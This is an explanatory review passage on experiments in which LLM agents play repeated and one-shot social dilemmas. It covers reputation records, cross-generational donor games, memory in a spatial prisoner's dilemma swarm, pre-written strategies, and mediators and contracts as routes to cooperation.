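Tewolde and colleagues tested both kinds of record with their six models. In each round, an agent met a random partner and saw the last three rounds of its own and its partner's play. One version of the record contained only this history, while the other also included what the earlier partners in those rounds had done in their own previous games. According to the prompt, there was an 80% chance of another round.

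The table shows how much of the possible gain from cooperation the models achieved, where 0% is the average payoff if everyone defects and 100% is the average if everyone cooperates.

| Version of the game | Prisoner's dilemma | Public goods | Traveler's dilemma | Trust game | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Single round** | 10% | 3% | 6% | 9% | 7% |
| **Fixed partner** | 77% | 33% | 36% | 89% | 59% |
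| **New partners, own records only** | 41% | 17% | 4% | 67% | 32% |
| **New partners, earlier partners' records too** | 36% | 10% | 2% | 43% | 23% |
| **Mediator** | 83% | 47% | 67% | 81% | 69% |
| **Contract** | 84% | 88% | 71% | 78% | 80% |

In the prisoner's dilemma and the public goods game, these figures are equivalent to cooperation rates. The trust game figures are less informative because, under that game's payoffs, the two players' average depends only on the choices of the player who can't earn 20 by defecting. The other player could defect every time without lowering the score.

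Models cooperated less with changing partners than with a fixed one in every game. One likely reason is that the population mixed all six models. Two cooperative agents can keep cooperating if they stay paired, but they keep meeting defectors when partners change. Tewolde and colleagues suggest that a few defectors could undermine cooperation across the whole population. Many agents also had a bad record from the start, because in the first round of the public goods game and the traveler's dilemma, every model except the two versions of Gemini free-rode or undercut its partner at least half the time.

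Adding the earlier partners' records didn't help. Whether it did any harm is less clear, because the two averages are uncertain by 14 and 10 percentage points, and most of the gap between them comes from the trust game. In the prisoner's dilemma, which version did better depended on the settings.

| Window | Continuation probability | Own records only | Earlier partners' records too |
|---|---|---|---|
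| **2** | 0.8 | 49% | 54% |
| **3** | 0.7 | 54% | 47% |
| **3** | 0.8 | 41% | 36% |
| **3** | 0.9 | 32% | 41% |
| **4** | 0.8 | 42% | 41% |

Tewolde and colleagues also report that agents with changing partners did better with shorter windows. The table partly supports this, since both versions did best with a window of 2 when the continuation probability was 0.8. However, cooperation didn't fall further between windows of 3 and 4, and each setting ran only three times. They also found less cooperation when the game was more likely to continue. Theory predicts the opposite, and the pattern isn't consistent in the version with more information.

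Agents cooperated less with partners that had just cooperated than with partners that had no record. This may be because the agents had already met defectors in earlier rounds. Everyone plays in every round, so partners without a record appear only in round 1, when the agent making the choice hasn't yet met a defector, whereas by round 5 it may have met several. A fair comparison would introduce a newcomer in a later round and see whether agents treated it better than a partner with a clean record. Agents did respond to bad records, defecting 80% to 100% of the time against partners that had just defected.

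The models' written reasoning also differed from what they wrote with a fixed partner. In the reputation games, 58% of their texts discussed uncertainty about the other players' intentions. The models did not justify their moves by reciprocity, even though the record had the information needed to reward cooperative partners.

### Reputation across generations

An older experiment suggests that information about a partner's earlier partners can help agents cooperate. Vallinder and Hughes had 12 copies of a model play a donor game for 12 rounds. Each agent started with 10 units and alternated between donating and receiving. No two agents met more than once. A donor could give any share of its units, and the recipient got twice that amount.

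The donor saw a short chain of past donations. If it met A, it saw what share A had given to B in the previous round, what B had given to C in the round before that, and what C had given to D one round earlier. It therefore saw only one of A's own donations. Vallinder and Hughes considered showing everyone's full history, but in informal tests, the models they tried couldn't use that much information.

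After the 12 rounds, the six richest agents survived. Six new agents read the survivors' one-sentence strategies as advice but saw none of the earlier moves. They then wrote their own strategies, and the game began again, for ten generations in all.

The results differed between the three models, each of which had five runs.

- Claude 3.5 Sonnet's average wealth rose over the generations, though cooperation took off in only three of the five runs.
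- GPT-4o's average wealth fell in all five runs, although the change was tiny in absolute terms.
- Gemini 1.5 Flash showed no reliable trend, and several of its runs improved before cooperation crashed.

Agents in the first generation gave away an average of 50%, 53% and 54% of their units in the three successful Claude runs, and 44% and 47% in the two failed runs. Vallinder and Hughes suggest that a society needs to start above some threshold to become cooperative. Five runs are too few to establish this, especially when only 3 percentage points separate the lowest successful run from the highest failed one.

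Cutting the chain from three donations to one reduced Claude's improvement and eliminated Gemini's. The longer chain may have helped agents recognise justified refusals, or it may have given them a better idea of how generous the population was. One Claude strategy from the tenth generation gave 76% of the weight to the recipient's own last donation, 19% to the next in the chain and 5% to the oldest.

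Vallinder and Hughes's agents received a record with a single chain and had already written a rule for using it. Tewolde and colleagues gave their agents a branching record of several players' games, which the agents had to interpret in every round. The extra information may have helped only when it was easy to use. The two experiments also differed in their models, games and selection methods, so this is only one possible explanation.

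It's also unclear how much of Claude's improvement came from selection. New Claude agents were often more generous than the survivors whose advice they had read, while new GPT-4o agents were often less generous. If new agents tend to donate more than the survivors, average donations will rise even if survival is random. In the most successful Claude run, selection favoured more generous agents in 6 of the 10 generations, an effect Vallinder and Hughes describe as quite weak.

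*LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (2026) addresses the problem by adding a neutral condition, in which strategies pass from one generation to the next without selection. Any change in that condition must come from how new agents rewrite the strategies. The agents are also not told the rules of their market. Vallinder and Hughes had told their agents that the best-performing half would survive, so those agents could plan for selection.

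In another version of the donor game, donors could pay to destroy twice that amount of the recipient's wealth. With this option, Claude agents became richer on average and Gemini agents much poorer. Gemini agents punished in 14.3% of their encounters and Claude agents in only 0.06%, so Claude's gain can't have come from frequent punishment. The threat may have been enough, or the gain may have been chance, since Claude's results varied widely from run to run, both with and without punishment.

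### Agents that can walk away

Reputation matters most when agents can use it to choose their partners. Hishiki, Arita and Suzuki (2026), in *How Memory Can Affect Collective and Cooperative Behaviors*, gave agents this choice in a simulation called the Social Particle Swarm. They placed 100 agents on a square 500 units wide whose opposite edges connect. At each of 500 steps, every agent played a prisoner's dilemma with every other agent within 50 units and could move up to 20 units. Nearer neighbours affected an agent's score more.

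The payoffs were T = 2, R = 1, P = −1 and S = −2. An agent with no neighbours scores 0, which is better than the −1 from mutual defection, so leaving is often a sensible response to a defector. Leaving also punishes the defector less than staying and defecting would, because a defector left alone scores 0 instead of −1 and may find another agent to exploit.

Each agent remembered its own last 0, 1, 2 or 3 encounters with each neighbour, so this memory wasn't a reputation in the usual sense. Agents could see their neighbours' current moves even with a memory length of 0, so that condition gave them more information than a history window of 0 did in the two-player experiments.

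The model was Gemini 2.0 Flash. In the main experiment, each agent had scores for five personality traits, including agreeableness and neuroticism. The table gives averages over 10 runs with personalities and 3 without.

| Memory length | Cooperation, with personalities | Neighbours, with personalities | Cooperation, no personalities | Neighbours, no personalities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **0** | 89.9% | 17.6 | 96.2% | 15.8 |
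| **1** | 26.0% | 3.8 | 83.4% | 7.1 |
| **2** | 13.9% | 2.7 | 75.0% | 7.6 |
| **3** | 7.8% | 2.5 | 50.9% | 7.1 |

With no memory, agents with personalities gathered into small cooperative clusters that merged into a large, stable one. With a memory length of 1, clusters formed, defectors invaded them, the clusters collapsed, and the cycle started again. With a length of 2, the agents gradually drifted apart, and with a length of 3, they quickly scattered into isolated defectors. Memory also lowered cooperation among agents without personalities, but much less steeply, and clusters kept forming and collapsing even with a length of 3.

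Cooperation was much higher with a fixed partner. Liu and colleagues' models almost always cooperated in the prisoner's dilemma when they had a window of 1 and wrote out their reasoning. Gemini 2.0 Flash wasn't one of those models, so changing partners may not explain the whole difference.

One possible explanation for the steep fall is that an agent in the swarm has to take the same action against all its neighbours, even though it can remember each one separately. It can't punish a defector without also defecting against every cooperator nearby, unless it moves away first. In Hishiki and colleagues' example prompt, one neighbour has cooperated and another has defected. The agent switches to defection and moves away from the defector, but its defection would harm the cooperative neighbour if the two were still in range. That neighbour would then remember a defection and might respond by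 defecting against everyone around it. Letting agents choose a separate action for each neighbour would test whether this is why memory is so harmful here.

### What personalities changed

Hishiki and colleagues attribute the effect of personalities to the differences they created between agents. Agents with low agreeableness or high neuroticism were more likely to defect, and their defections stayed in other agents' memories and spread distrust. At a memory length of 1, cooperation did correlate positively with agreeableness (0.55) and negatively with neuroticism (−0.23). Agreeable agents also moved less, and extraverted ones moved more, as in earlier experiments with people.

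However, the comparison can't separate the effect of variety from the effect of the prompt's wording. Removing the personalities also removed the section of the prompt that described the model's agreeableness, neuroticism and other traits. In the experiments on persona formats, a change of wording alone shifted cooperation by tens of points. Giving every agent the same average scores would keep the section but remove the variety. If cooperation then stayed high, the explanation would be much more convincing.

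### Whether the model reads long memories more negatively

To find out how memory affected the agents, Hishiki and colleagues collected sentences containing words such as "past", "history" or "previous" from the agents' stated reasons. A small language model then scored the tone of each sentence from −1 (negative) to +1 (positive).

| Average tone in | No memory | 1 encounter | 2 encounters | 3 encounters |
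|---|---|---|---|---|
| **First 30 steps** | +0.49 | +0.24 | +0.21 | −0.09 |
| **All 500 steps** | +0.60 | +0.06 | −0.02 | −0.24 |

They conclude that Gemini interprets longer memories more negatively. They argue that this is a property of the model, because the pattern appeared in the first 30 steps, before the groups had settled into cooperation or defection.

Agents can defect against each other many times in thirty steps. Those with longer memories had more old defections to mention, and a sentence that accurately reports a defection may well be scored as negative in tone. The tone could therefore reflect what was in the memory more than how the model interpreted it. The reasons are also poor evidence of what caused the moves, because the prompt asked for them after the moves.

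The original version of the paper compared Gemini with Gemma 3 4B, a much smaller open-weight model from Google, and found the opposite effect in Gemma. Gemma agents cooperated only about 28% of the time with no memory. With longer memories, they cooperated more and formed dense cooperative clusters. Their comments about the past also became less negative as memory grew. Hishiki and colleagues thought differences in safety training might explain why the two models behaved differently, but the models also differed in size and in other ways.

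The revised version drops Gemma and adds the runs without personalities. It still concludes that how a model interprets memory can determine whether memory helps or harms cooperation, but its evidence now comes only from Gemini, where longer memory always lowered cooperation. The Gemma result is still a reason not to assume that other models would behave like Gemini.

### Writing the strategy in advance

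An agent can follow a strategy written in advance instead of rereading its history before every move. In *Will Systems of LLM Agents Cooperate* (Willis, Du and colleagues, 2025), GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote complete strategies for the repeated prisoner's dilemma. GPT-4o then turned them into Python programs, which played 1,000-round matches against each other.

A program still uses the history, but only as its rule specifies. A longer prompt can't make its behaviour drift, as it did with Llama 2 against an opponent that always defected. People can also inspect and test the program before using it. But the rule can't adapt to situations its author didn't anticipate.

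For each prompt, Willis and colleagues collected 25 aggressive, 25 cooperative and 25 neutral strategies from each model. The cooperative and neutral ones mostly cooperated first and then played something like tit for tat. In the GPT-4o results, they cooperated with each other in at least 99% of rounds. Claude's strategies often compared the two players' running totals, which GPT-4o's didn't. Some of Claude's aggressive strategies tried cooperating again after several rounds of mutual defection.

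The table shows average points per round with the standard prompt and no noise. The payoffs were T = 5, R = 3, P = 1 and S = 0.

| Who wrote the strategies | Aggressive against aggressive | Aggressive against cooperative | Cooperative against aggressive | Cooperative against cooperative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **GPT-4o** | 1.81 | 2.09 | 1.55 | 3.00 |
| **Claude 3.5 Sonnet** | 1.56 | 1.42 | 1.41 | 2.99 |

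If partners meet at random, whether cooperation pays depends on how common it is. Suppose a share x of the population uses GPT-4o's cooperative strategies and the rest use its aggressive ones. The cooperative strategies earn more on average when

$$1.55(1-x)+3.00x \;>\; 1.81(1-x)+2.09x$$

which is true if x is above about 22%. For Claude the threshold is about 9%, because its aggressive strategies gain almost nothing from exploiting cooperative ones. Below these thresholds, aggressive strategies do better and selection would tend to eliminate the cooperative ones.

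The thresholds disappear with the other two prompts. In one, the model had to criticise and rewrite its strategy. The other described a real-world situation, such as a trade negotiation, before explaining the game. With either prompt, both models' cooperative strategies earned more than their aggressive ones, whether the opponent was cooperative or aggressive. The wording of the prompt can therefore determine whether a few cooperators would survive among aggressive players, even when the rules are fixed in advance.

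### Mediators and contracts

Agents can also cooperate without a record of past play if they can make binding arrangements. Tewolde and colleagues tested two such arrangements in single-round games. The agents proposed their own versions and voted on them before playing.

A mediator is a third party that plays for anyone who delegates to it, following a plan that everyone can see. In the prisoner's dilemma, a good plan is to cooperate if both players delegate and defect if only one does. With payoffs of 300, 200, 100 and 0, two players who delegate earn 200 each, while a player who refuses when the other delegates earns at most 100. Delegating never earns less than choosing a move oneself, so an agent can delegate without knowing anything about its partner's past.

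A contract changes the payoffs through payments between the players. Suppose a defector has to pay the other player 150 points. Defecting against a cooperator then earns 150 instead of 300, while cooperating against a defector earns 150 instead of 0.

| | Other player cooperates | Other player defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 200 | 150 |
| **Defect** | 150 | 100 |

Cooperation now earns more whatever the other player does. Any payment above 100 points has this effect.

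Across the four games, the models achieved 69% of the possible gain with a mediator and 80% with a contract, compared with at most 32% when they had to rely on reputation. In most settings, at least one proposal won every agent's approval 70% to 90% of the time, so a group often needed only one agent to propose a good arrangement. The weaker models GPT-4o and Qwen3-30B often failed to delegate to the winning mediator, and GPT-4o achieved only 24% of the possible gain with a mediator.

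Tewolde and colleagues also simulated what would happen if users kept switching to the models that earned the most. Mediators, contracts and repeated play with a fixed partner all produced almost full cooperation. The team didn't run this simulation for reputation, because an agent's score under reputation depends on the whole sequence of partners it meets. Mediators and contracts also require somebody to carry out the mediator's plan or enforce the payments.
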